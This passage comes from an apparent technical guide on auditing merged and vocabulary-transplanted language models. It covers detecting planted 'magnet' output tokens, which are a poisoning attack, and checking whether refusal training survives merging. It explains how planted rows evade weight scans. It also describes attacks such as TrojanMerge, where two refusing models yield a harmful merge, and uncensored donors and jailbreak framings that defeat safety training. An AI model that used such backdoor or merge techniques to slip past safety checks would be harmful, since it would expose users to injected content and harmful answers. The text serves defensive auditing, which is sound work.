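| Repetition prompts | Tokens the model can't produce | Passes easily |
| *GlitchMiner* | Tokens that leave the model undecided | Looks healthy if the token takes most of the probability |
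| Miyashita's score | Short output rows | Looks healthy if the row is long |

A dominant magnet token can still show up indirectly, because other tokens fail when the model is asked to repeat them and produces the magnet token instead. A deployer who finds thousands of unexpected failures should check what the model wrote in each case. If it wrote the same wrong token each time, that token is probably the cause.

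### Planted rows and the limits of scanning

Liu and colleagues ran a version of Magikarp on the planted tokens from their 20 pairs of small models. It flagged a token if its row was among the shortest 1% in the vocabulary or if it pointed in nearly the same direction as the unused tokens. The length criterion flagged five of the 20 planted tokens and the direction criterion flagged none, so 15 went undetected.

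Those five are less of a success than they seem, because the shortest 1% of a 150,000-token vocabulary is 1,500 tokens, nearly all of them harmless. The donor hardly ever produces the planted token, so the token might well fail the repetition prompts in the donor and look like an ordinary under-trained token. Liu and colleagues also explain that the short rows were a side effect of how they kept the donor from producing the token, and that an attacker could control the length directly.

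Another measure tested was the share of a row's length that lies outside the donor's main directions. The planted rows fell in the middle of the normal range on this measure, so any cutoff strict enough to catch them would also have rejected many ordinary tokens.

A theorem in the paper generalises this result. Suppose a detector judges each donor row by a single number, such as its length, and the attacker can adjust that number without changing what the row does in either model. The attacker can then pick its value at random from the values that normal tokens have. Planted and normal rows now look the same to the detector, so a rule that catches most of the planted rows must also reject most of the normal ones. If the detector misses a share δ of planted rows, and a share ε of normal tokens lies outside the range the attacker can reach, then

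share of normal tokens rejected ≥ 1 − δ − ε

With ε at 5%, a test that catches 90% of planted rows must also reject at least 85% of the normal vocabulary. Measuring several numbers does not help if the attacker can adjust each one independently.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can change the donor's row while the resulting row in the base stays exactly the same. With 64 shared tokens and base rows of many hundreds of numbers, almost any change to the coefficients will also change the base's row, at least slightly. Real attacks can tolerate a small change in that row, but the theorem does not establish how large it can be. The 20 pairs are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that these scans fail in practice.

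Both the scan and the theorem concern rows in the donor. The attacker has less freedom in the composed model, because a planted row has to score highly to have any effect. The deployer can run ordinary text through the composed model, average the *h* vectors and multiply each new output row by that average. Donor-only tokens that score as high as common words would deserve a closer look. No one appears to have tested this as a detector, and it would miss a token that scores highly only in unusual contexts. However, the attacker can't freely lower the score without weakening the attack.

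The scanner's failure may help auditors check reserved entries. Spare entries that nobody has trained should have similar output rows, and none of the 20 planted rows resembled those of unused tokens. A planted row in a spare slot should therefore stand out from its neighbours, although the row of a trained chat marker would too.

A clean result is good evidence against accidental faults in how the model reads its vocabulary, if the deployer has tested every donor-only token with the repetition prompts. It is very weak evidence against planted tokens. Suppose an auditor thinks a particular donor token has a 1% chance of being planted. If 75% of planted tokens and about 98% of normal ones pass the two criteria, a pass lowers that chance only to about 0.8%. A pass may be even weaker evidence than this, since an attacker who controls the length could make all the planted tokens pass.

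## Measuring which tokens the model produces before and after composition

A magnet token may look ordinary in the weights, but it has to appear in the model's answers to do any harm. The most direct way to find one is to let the composed model write many answers, count how often each token appears, and compare the counts with those of a reference model. Liu and colleagues propose three tests along these lines:

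| Test | Healthy result | Unhealthy result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in every token's emission rate | Small changes, spread over many related words | One token, or a tight group, rises sharply in answers where it makes no sense |
| Near-empty prompts | Common words and generic openings come first | A rare word or a specific name comes first |
| Several temperatures and unrelated topics | The likeliest tokens change with the topic | The same token stays near the top throughout |

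Liu and colleagues have not fully evaluated these proposals. As of early December 2026, nobody else seems to have measured how many faulty models the tests catch or how many sound ones they flag.

### The emission-rate difference

The first test has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred prompts of different kinds, including some from the product's real use.
2. Have the composed model and the reference write one answer to each, with the settings planned for release. Save the token numbers as well as the text.
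3. For every vocabulary entry, work out the share of answers that contain it at least once.
4. Subtract the reference's rate from the composed model's rate, and sort the tokens by the difference.
5. Read the answers that contain the tokens at the top of the list.

Suppose that after a merge, the share of answers containing "however" falls from 20% to 14%, while the share containing "but" rises from 50% to 57%. A benign merge produces changes like these. But if a product name rises from 0% to 40% and appears in answers on unrelated topics, such as fractions and soup, it is almost certainly a magnet token.

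New prompts give more information than repeated answers to the same prompt, which tend to resemble each other. The deployer should calculate a separate rate for each kind of prompt, because the rates can vary widely. With Gemma 2 2B as base and Qwen2's vocabulary, the token that Liu and colleagues planted appeared in 14% of answers to general instructions, 37% of answers to reading questions and 77% of answers to mathematics problems. With Qwen2 0.5B as base and Gemma 3's vocabulary, the ranking was reversed, with rates of 64%, 29% and 18% respectively.

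The emission rate can barely rise for tokens that already appear in nearly every answer, such as "the". For these, the deployer should also compare each token's share of all generated tokens before and after composition.

If the composed model keeps the base's vocabulary, the deployer can reduce sampling noise by giving both models the same random seed for each prompt. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a before-and-after test of edited weights that does this by computing each seed from the problem's identifier. Shared seeds don't help after a transplant, when the vocabularies differ.

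### Tokens with no earlier rate

The subtraction fails for the tokens that matter most after a transplant. The base never had the donor-only tokens, so it has no earlier rate for them. Treating the missing rate as zero would put thousands of ordinary words at the top of the list, just because the composed model now writes them as one token instead of two. Liu and colleagues do not explain what to use instead, but there are three possible substitutes:

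| Substitute for the missing rate | Works best for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The token's rate in the donor | Tokens planted so as to stay quiet in the donor | The donor overproduces the token too, or writes very differently from the base |
| Its rate in a clean rebuild | Any token, if a trusted original of the donor exists | The rebuild uses the same poisoned donor |
| The rate of the same text in the base's answers | Names, insults, tags and other distinctive text | The text is a common word or a fragment of many words |

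The donor's rate is the easiest to get, since the donor and the composed model split text the same way. But a transplanted model should still write mostly like its base, so if the donor is a Japanese model and the base an English one, hundreds of harmless tokens will have very different rates in the donor and the composed model.

A clean rebuild has the same base and vocabulary as the composed model, which removes this difference in style. It has to use the donor's original files, though, or both models will contain the same magnet token. If the attacker added the token to a copy of a well-known model, a rebuild from the original won't have it, so the token's expected rate is zero and every appearance in the composed model counts as evidence.

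Counting text in the finished answers needs no extra model. The base can still write the words that donor-only tokens stand for by using several of its own tokens, possibly in more than one way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of a space followed by "cat", which can be a single token, a space plus "cat", or a space plus "c" and "at". The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. The probability of a piece of text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce it, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) sets out formally. Searching the finished answers for the text finds it whichever token sequence produced it, so there is no need to compute this sum separately.

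This works well for a tag like the one in Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, which the base would almost never write. It works badly for "in", which is part of so many longer words that the base's rate is already close to 100%. It doesn't work at all for tokens that hold only part of a character, so the deployer has to count those by token ID and compare the counts with the donor's or the rebuild's.

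The deployer should also cut all answers to the same length in bytes before counting, or longer tokens will raise the rates of harmless words.

### Near-empty prompts

For the second test, the deployer gives the model a nearly empty prompt, such as a single space or a stock opening phrase, and lists the most probable next tokens. One forward pass (a single run of the network over the text) gives these probabilities exactly. The planted rows in the study pointed towards the base's average *h*, so they scored well in almost any context, and a nearly empty prompt does little to raise the scores of other tokens.

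Undamaged models can also produce odd results. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models 36 prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and collected 256,000 texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, which GPT-OSS almost never did. A list of code symbols after an empty prompt would be normal for some model families but not others, so the deployer should run the same prompts on the base model.

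The same goes for repetition loops, another sign of damage that Liu and colleagues mention. Kwon and Zou counted a text as looping if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. They found loops in 6.8% of all texts, and the rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Some of Llama's loops repeated links to personal social media accounts, which an auditor could easily mistake for planted advertising in a composed model.

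Most of these loops started late, after about 3,000 characters on average in DeepSeek and more than 6,000 in Qwen and GPT-OSS. A 256-token English answer ends at roughly 1,000 characters, so a composed model that often loops within that length should be inspected more closely. For long answers, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* uses a simpler rule, which flags an answer that reaches the length limit if its last 6,000 characters compress to less than 15% of their size. Neither rule would catch a token that appears once per answer.

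Kwon and Zou ran their prompts without a chat template because the models often just asked what the user wanted when one was applied. Someone deploying a chat product should test with and without the template. Testing with it shows what users will get, but the template can hide a preference that would appear in longer or more unusual conversations.

### Temperatures and unrelated topics

The third test looks for a token that stays likely when everything else changes. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the model favours its most probable tokens. With *s* as a token's score and τ as the temperature, the probability becomes

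p(t) = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ_v exp(s_v / τ)

At a temperature of 1, this is the model's ordinary probability. As the temperature approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. Liu and colleagues suggest trying temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, and looking for tokens that remain among the top candidates at every setting and on unrelated topics.

A token that passes this test may still be harmful. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the best token has a probability of 60% and a magnet token has 1%. The odds against the magnet token are 60 to 1 at that temperature and about 350 to 1 at 0.7, and it never appears at 0. Yet a token with a 1% chance at every step appears in most answers at a temperature of 1. Stability across temperatures is a sign of a dominant magnet token, while a sparse one will seem to disappear as the temperature falls.

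Top-p sampling has a similar effect. It keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, which was 90% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If the top token has a probability of 95%, it is the only one kept, and a magnet token with 1% can't appear at that step. The most sensitive setting is therefore a temperature of 1 with top-p switched off. This setting is worth testing separately even if the product will use safer ones, since someone may change them later.

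Commas, line breaks and "the" also rank near the top on every topic, so only a comparison with the base model can distinguish them from a magnet token. The test can also miss a magnet token. Liu and colleagues aimed their rows at the average *h* for general text, but they note that a direction typical of one task would work equally well. Such a token could look normal after empty prompts and on most topics, and appear only in, say, legal summaries, which is a good reason to include the product's own tasks among the prompts.

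### How many answers it takes

Small probabilities add up quickly over a long answer. A token with the same chance *q* at each of *T* steps appears at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^T:

| Chance at each step | Share of 256-token answers | Share of 1,024-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.26% | 1.0% |

In practice, the chance of producing a token varies from step to step. If the higher chances are concentrated in a few answers, the emission rate will be lower than the average chance suggests.

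The number of answers then determines which emission rates the deployer is likely to notice. If a token appears in a share *r* of answers, *n* independent prompts all miss it with a probability of (1 − r)^n:

| True emission rate | Missed by 256 prompts | Missed by 768 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | 0.04% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 28% | 2.1% | 598 |
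| 0.1% | 77% | 46% | 2,995 |

Liu and colleagues used 768 prompts. In a test of that size, a token that appears in 0.5% of answers would nearly always appear at least once. If a product writes a million answers a day, that token would appear in 5,000 of them.

For the uncertainty in a measured rate, they use the Wilson interval. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of answers and *z* = 1.96, the 95% range is

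[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

A token found in 12 of 768 answers has a measured rate of 1.6% and a range of 0.9% to 2.7%. The Wilson formula is most useful for tokens that never appeared, because the simpler textbook formula gives them a range of zero width. For these tokens, the Wilson upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 1.5% for 256 answers and 0.5% for 768. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the deployer would need about 3,800 answers in which the token never appeared.

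### Testing a whole vocabulary at once

These calculations apply to one token chosen in advance, but the deployer doesn't know which token to suspect and has to test them all. With 100,000 tokens and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the tests could produce up to 5,000 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted chance of a false alarm on each token to 0.05/100,000, or one in two million.

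A token can meet that requirement with few appearances. Suppose it appears in *k* of the composed model's answers and in none of the reference's. If the two models were equally likely to produce it, the chance that all *k* appearances would be in the composed model's answers is ½^k. Five appearances are enough for a single test at the 5% level, and 21 are enough for 100,000 tests, because each further appearance halves the probability. In 768 answers, 21 appearances is a rate of 2.7%. A token needs a true rate of about 3.5% to reach that count nine times out of ten.

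The published results allow a rough check of this cutoff. Of the 20 planted tokens in the small models, 16 appeared in at least 21 of the 768 answers. Two more appeared in eight and six answers, and the last two never appeared. If the proper rate of each token was zero, the test would have caught 16 of the 20, including every one that users would have seen often. It is less clear how many other tokens the test would have wrongly flagged, since Liu and colleagues measured only the planted ones.

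Splitting the work into two rounds makes the test more sensitive. The first round produces a shortlist of, say, the 50 tokens with the largest increases. The second tests only those 50 on fresh prompts, so a token that appears ten times after composition and never before is enough to show a statistically significant increase. Reusing the first round's prompts would invalidate the test, because some tokens made the shortlist by luck.

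Shuffling the answers is another way to find out how large a difference chance alone can produce. For each prompt, a script decides at random whether to swap the two models' answers. It then recalculates all the differences and records the largest. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the deployer how big the largest difference in the whole vocabulary tends to be when answers are assigned to the models at random. The method needs no new answers, and it accounts for words whose frequencies rise and fall together.

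*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It measures how often such tests detect a model that someone has quantized, watermarked, fine-tuned or replaced, using 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages in five languages. This is the closest published method to the emission-rate test, but it can't show whether one token is responsible for a difference. Every merge or transplant changes the output somehow, so a sensitive enough test will find a difference between the composed model and its base.

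Passing the cutoff likewise shows only that a token's emission rate really changed. A model merged with a programming donor should use more brackets, for example, so someone still has to read the answers to tell an expected change from a fault. A significant difference from a clean rebuild is much stronger evidence of a problem, because the two models should write alike.

### Reading probabilities directly

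Sampling keeps one token per position and discards the probabilities the model computed. If a token has a 0.1% chance at some position, the sampled answer will almost certainly contain a different token there. A forward pass over an existing text gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. It is also much faster than generation, because the model can process all positions of an existing text together but generates new text one token at a time.

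Saving every probability is impractical because 768 texts of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 would produce about 25 billion of them, or 100 GB at four bytes each. The deployer only needs to keep a running record of each token's average probability, its highest probability, and the number of positions where its probability exceeded some threshold. They can also compute probabilities at other temperatures from the same scores during the same pass.

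While preparing their experiments, Liu and colleagues recorded how often the planted token ranked first at positions in Wikipedia text, as a quick, crude proxy for its emission rate. This measure finds dominant tokens but misses sparse ones, so a deployer should record a token's probability as well as its rank.

The base's saved answers are a good starting text because they can't contain the magnet token. The composed model's own answers should go through the same process, since it may produce contexts that the base never does. Only the part of each answer before a token's first appearance matters for the emission rate, because later appearances don't change whether the answer contains the token.

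After a transplant, the composed model and the donor split text identically, so the deployer can compare their probabilities position by position. The base may split a word that is a single token in the donor's vocabulary into several tokens, in which case the deployer can multiply their probabilities. For example, if the base gives the first of two tokens a 2% chance and the second a 50% chance after the first, the word has a probability of at least 1% at that position, since other ways of splitting the word can only add to the total.

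Reading probabilities reveals a token that is slightly likely in many contexts, but misses one that is very likely only in contexts the test didn't include. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, *n* random inputs will almost always show none of it, whether its true probability is one in ten billion or far less.

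Current methods for estimating such rare events are not ready for an audit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on tokens that rank first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned zero, the most dangerous result in a safety check. A method that works on the network's internal vectors tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The tested models had one, two or four layers, while deployed models typically have dozens.

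### What the calibration bound guarantees

Liu and colleagues also show how to turn these probabilities into an upper limit on the emission rate. The deployer picks a threshold *q* and measures at what share of test positions a new token reaches it. If the share is below δ, the token passes, and its emission rate in answers of *T* tokens is

emission rate ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^T + δT

The first part covers answers in which the token's probability stays below *q* at every position. The second covers answers in which it reaches *q* or more at one or more positions. Each position has a chance below δ of being such an exception, so the chance of at least one among *T* positions is below δT. The bound is pessimistic because it counts all of those answers, including any in which the token never appears.

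With *T* at 256 and both *q* and δ at 0.0001, the two parts are 2.5% and 2.6%, and the limit is about 5%. Even if no position reaches the threshold, the deployer needs about 30,000 positions to show with 95% confidence that δ is this small, because 0.9999^30,000 is roughly 5%. With 300 clean positions, δ could still be 1%, which makes δT 256%, a useless limit on a rate that can't exceed 100%. The limit only drops below 100% after nearly 800 clean positions. To cover 100,000 different tokens at once with the same confidence, the deployer would need about 145,000 positions.

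Those numbers are valid only if positions are independent. Neighbouring positions in one answer share a topic and most of their context, so 30,000 positions from about 117 answers provide less information than one position from each of 30,000 texts.

Plain sampling does at least as well with the same amount of text. If a token never appears in 117 answers of 256 tokens each, its emission rate is below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. The bound can nearly match this if the token's probability stays far below *q*, because the deployer can then choose a smaller *q*, leaving only the 2.6%. The bound is faster to compute because the model only has to process existing text. The forward passes are more useful for finding suspicious tokens than for the guarantee. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that tests the bound in practice.

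The bound also holds only for the sampling settings the deployer used to measure the probabilities. Top-p sampling at 90% discards some tokens and raises the probabilities of the rest by as much as 11%, so the deployer should measure probabilities after that step and at the temperature planned for release.

A more serious condition is that the test prompts must resemble real use. The proof assumes that a token that rarely reaches *q* in the test will reach it just as rarely at every position in the answers users receive. No amount of test text can establish this, and the assumption failed in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments. The planted token had appeared in every answer a composed model gave to GSM8K problems. After they fine-tuned the model on such problems, the token appeared in none of 256 answers, but it appeared in 96% of texts when the same model continued Wikipedia articles.

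## Testing whether safety training survived the composition

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and composition can unintentionally undo part of that training. Counting tokens won't reveal the problem, because a weakened model may answer harmful requests in ordinary words. The deployer instead compares how the composed model and its source models respond to the same requests.

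### Why refusals can weaken

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of the network. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, and that a single direction in its internal vectors accounts for much of the difference between refusing and complying. When they removed the matching direction from the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K and MMLU scores fell by only a point each. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed single directions from the internal vectors of six models. Refusals clearly fell in four, though the direction that mattered differed between models.

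Ordinary merging treats the weights behind refusals like any others. If a donor started from the pretrained version of a model, which had no safety training, averaging dilutes the base's safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Blending the chat models back towards their pretrained versions lowered their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, to roughly the pretrained level.

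Harmless training can either weaken or strengthen a model's refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), adapters trained only on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless adapter training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

A transplant could also weaken safety training, because it changes the tokens for much of what the model reads. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) shows that harmful requests can get past safety training when they are split into unusual tokens, even though the model still understands them. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates from before and after a transplant, so a deployer has to measure them.

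### What happened to merged models

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) found that plain merging of skilled models into a safety-trained one made it less safe, and that a single misaligned model could compromise the result.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, measured the effect on Llama 3 8B with two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered, and its accuracy on GSM8K where they reported it:

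| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained chat model | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics donor | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| Programming donor | 61.3% | 90.4% | – |
| Chat + mathematics, task arithmetic | 26.5% | 28.9% | 54.6% |
| Chat + programming, task arithmetic | 38.0% | 31.1% | – |
| All three, task arithmetic | 32.0% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| All three, LED-Merging | 20.8% | 10.4% | 52.4% |

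The task-arithmetic merges were less safe than the chat model but safer than the worst donor. A merge can also be less safe than every model that went into it. When the same researchers merged a Mistral chat model with a mathematics donor using TIES, which discards conflicting weight differences, the result answered 62% of HarmBench requests, compared with 55% and 46% for the two original models.

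Ma, Shi and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 120 merges and 400 HarmBench requests. They combined three bases with a mathematics donor or an "uncensored" one, meaning a model from which someone has deliberately removed refusals. The ranges below cover four merging methods and five merge strengths:

| Base | Before merging | With the mathematics donor | With the uncensored donor |
|---|---|---|---|
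| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 8–18% | 24–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 6–8% | 18–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 50–67% | 51–65% |

Qwen and Llama appeared safer after merging with the mathematics donor, but the researchers attribute most of that improvement to scoring errors, mainly on requests for copyrighted text. Mistral already had weak safety training and got worse with either donor. The choice of merging method made little difference here, whereas in the *LED-Merging* experiments the results with the programming donor ranged from 15% to 45% depending on the method. This may be because those experiments tuned the settings separately for each method.

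Testing only plain requests can also make a model look safer than it is. Ma, Shi and colleagues put 50 of the requests into well-known jailbreak framings, which disguise a request or tell the model to ignore its rules. Gemma 2 9B merged with a mathematics donor answered 2% of the plain requests but 60% of the disguised ones. Only a comparison with the base model shows whether merging caused such a weakness. The unmerged Gemma answered 64% of the disguised requests, so the merged model had inherited the weakness. Merging Phi-4-mini with an uncensored donor, however, raised its rate for disguised requests from 16% to 72%.

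### Donors with their refusals removed

Uncensored models are easy to find, and merges often include them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 547 merges on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. New originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool automated their production in November 2025. The search relied mainly on keywords and known producers, so it probably missed merges whose makers don't mention including an uncensored model.

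A label such as "uncensored" is not a reliable guide to a model's behaviour. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested six public checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 7B that their makers described as uncensored or as having refusals removed. Five answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but the sixth answered 21%, almost the same as the original model. A later version from the same maker as the sixth answered 68%. When they merged this later version into Qwen at a strength of 0.6, the merged model answered 62%.

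They also tried to recognise such donors from their weights alone, by comparing each donor's weight changes with those of a known uncensored model. This worked for a donor made with the same procedure as that model, but another donor, which answered 63% of harmful requests, looked no more suspicious than one trained on mathematics. Sending harmful requests to the donor is the more sensitive test. Ability scores can't replace it, because the merge with the donor that answered 63% of harmful requests scored 79% on GSM8K, one point below the base.

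### Safe parts, unsafe whole

In April 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, showed that someone can prepare two models which mostly refuse harmful requests on their own but comply once merged. They call the attack TrojanMerge. The table gives the share of harmful answers to AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests:

| Family | Original parts | Altered parts | Originals merged | Altered parts merged |
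|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 26.3%, 29.0% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 21.9% | 23.1%, 26.2% | 24.0% | 85.4% |

A deployer who tested the two Mistral models only separately could have approved both and then released a merge that answered about six in seven harmful requests. Approval therefore has to depend on tests of the composed model. Unlike a backdoor, this fault needs no trigger, so an ordinary refusal test of the merged model would expose it.

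The altered parts looked less benign than the study's summary suggests. Three of the six answered far more harmful requests than their originals, and all six lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU. Comparing them with the originals would have raised suspicion, but an attacker can publish an altered model as a new fine-tune, so that auditors have no original to compare it with. The experiments altered both parts, so a merge of models from unrelated publishers is harder to attack this way.

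The Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests at a merge strength of 0.4 and to 81% at full strength. A deployer should therefore test the exact merge planned for release, and test again if anyone changes the recipe.

### Merging methods designed to keep safety

Several methods are designed to protect refusals during a merge. LED-Merging looks for the weights that matter most to each skill and to safety, and keeps the donors from changing the same ones. It lowered the rates of harmful responses, but the merged models did poorly at mathematics. Its three-part Llama merge scored 52% on GSM8K, while the chat model alone scored 81%. In Mistral, it cut the HarmBench rate from 55% to 16%, but the merge added almost no mathematical skill as measured by GSM8K, where accuracy stayed at 50% although the mathematics donor scored 75%.

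SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge both remove donor changes that affect the refusal direction. SafeMERGE drops the changes to whole layers, while SubSafe-Merge removes only the component along that direction. In Ma, Shi and colleagues' comparison, a plain merge of Qwen with an uncensored donor answered 46% of harmful requests. The two methods reduced this to 17% and 18%, with no loss on GSM8K. But both merges still answered about three quarters of the disguised requests, as the base did. When the donor's refusals had been removed by a different procedure, SubSafe-Merge only reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 47% to 45%.

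*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which averages a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning and needs no extra safety data. Testing is still necessary with any of these methods. TrojanMerge defeated Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware method, the only one it was tested against, which gave nearly all the weight to one of the two altered models and so failed to produce a balanced merge.

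### Choosing the requests

The test needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Without the second set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

| Test set | Contents | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, including 400 plain text requests | Mixes several kinds of harm into one score |
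| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests in 44 categories | Only about ten per category |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful counterparts | Too small to detect slight changes |
| OR-Bench, FalseReject | Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | Don't show on their own whether a model is safe |
| XSafety | 14 safety issues in ten languages | May not include the product's languages |

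Some older sets have become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined four sets from HELM Safety, a widely used benchmark suite, and found three saturated, meaning that most models already score near the top. A saturated set can still reveal a large loss, such as a drop from 99% to 80%, but a slightly weakened model may still refuse its easy requests. The fourth set, HarmBench, wasn't saturated, but it measures more than one ability. On some of its questions, models from different developers score differently even when their overall tendency to refuse is the same. A deployer should report results for each kind of harm separately and compare the composed model with its own base rather than with other companies' models.

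Public requests also leak into training and tuning. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) notes that JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, two other popular sets, share some requests with AdvBench, so good results on all three are not independent evidence. A donor may also have learned from WildJailbreak, which offers about 262,000 training examples. Testing with a hundred or more unpublished requests, written for the product's own risks, helps show whether a model refuses harmful requests in general or only familiar ones.

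### Running the test

The deployer sends every request to the base model, each donor and the composed model, and saves the answers. The composed model should run with the chat template, system prompt and sampling settings that the product will use. Donors keep their own templates, as in the ability tests, but get the same system prompt where possible.

These details can change the result. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B refused 74% of harmless questions about offensive language when the prompt didn't insist on an answer, and models generally refused less when it did. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that system prompts also changed how often audio-language models refused harmless requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the temperature could substantially alter safety scores, so it makes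 sense to sample several answers to each request if the product will use random sampling.

The requests should cover every language that the product supports or a donor model adds. A fluent speaker should check the translations, because a clumsy one can make a harmful request unintelligible or a harmless one sound threatening.

The test also needs conversations where the risky request comes after several ordinary turns, or where the user rephrases it after a refusal. Fixed scripts keep the comparison fair because every model gets the same user messages. Automated attackers that adapt to each answer can try more approaches, but a low success rate may only mean that the attacker is weak. For example, Ma, Shi and colleagues' merge of Qwen with an uncensored donor answered 46% of risky requests when asked plainly, but a multi-turn attacker succeeded with only 14%.

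### Checking the grader

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so another model usually grades them. The grader should record refusal and harm separately, because an answer that explains the dangers of a request without helping with it is neither a refusal nor harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a separate grader for each, Llama Guard for harm and WildGuard for refusal.

Graders vary in quality. Ma, Shi and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and measured how well each grader agreed with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. HarmBench's grader reached 0.78, but Llama Guard reached only 0.42 because it flagged too many answers. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, simple rules for recognising refusals disagreed with a grading model on 4% to 15% of answers to harmful requests,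 and generally undercounted refusals. That study also labels unfinished answers separately.

A grader's errors can differ between models, which matters more for this comparison than its average accuracy. If *r* is the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s r + f (1 − r)

Suppose both models give harmful answers 5% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those. If the grader also wrongly flags 2% of the base model's harmless answers but 12% of the composed model's, the measured rates would be about 6% and 16%, and the composed model would wrongly appear less safe than the base.

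*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of grading error. After the researchers trained Qwen3 4B to answer science questions with a single letter, Llama Guard rated 49% of its answers to safety prompts as harmful, up from 27%. Many answers to those prompts were now just a letter, and Llama Guard often labelled these unsafe. The paper recommends also measuring the perplexity of the answers to spot incoherent text.

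People should label at least 100 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and include every language in the sample. They should also read every pair of answers for which the grader's verdict changed between the base and the composed model. If the verdict changes for 10% of 400 requests, that is only 40 pairs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) has good labelling instructions for harmless requests, in which an answer counts as a refusal if it sounds helpful but withholds what the user asked for.

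### Reading the four possible shifts

| Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Safety training has weakened | Each donor's refusals, and the merge strength |
| Rise | Rise | The model has become too cautious | How often it refuses the product's real requests |
| Fall | Rise | The model distinguishes the two kinds less well, or writes incoherent text | The answers themselves, and their perplexity |
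| Rise | Fall | A real improvement, or a grading error | Human labels, and whether the harmless answers are useful |

Refusal rates often rise on both the harmful and harmless sets. *BioTIER* (2026) cites OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models, in which those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

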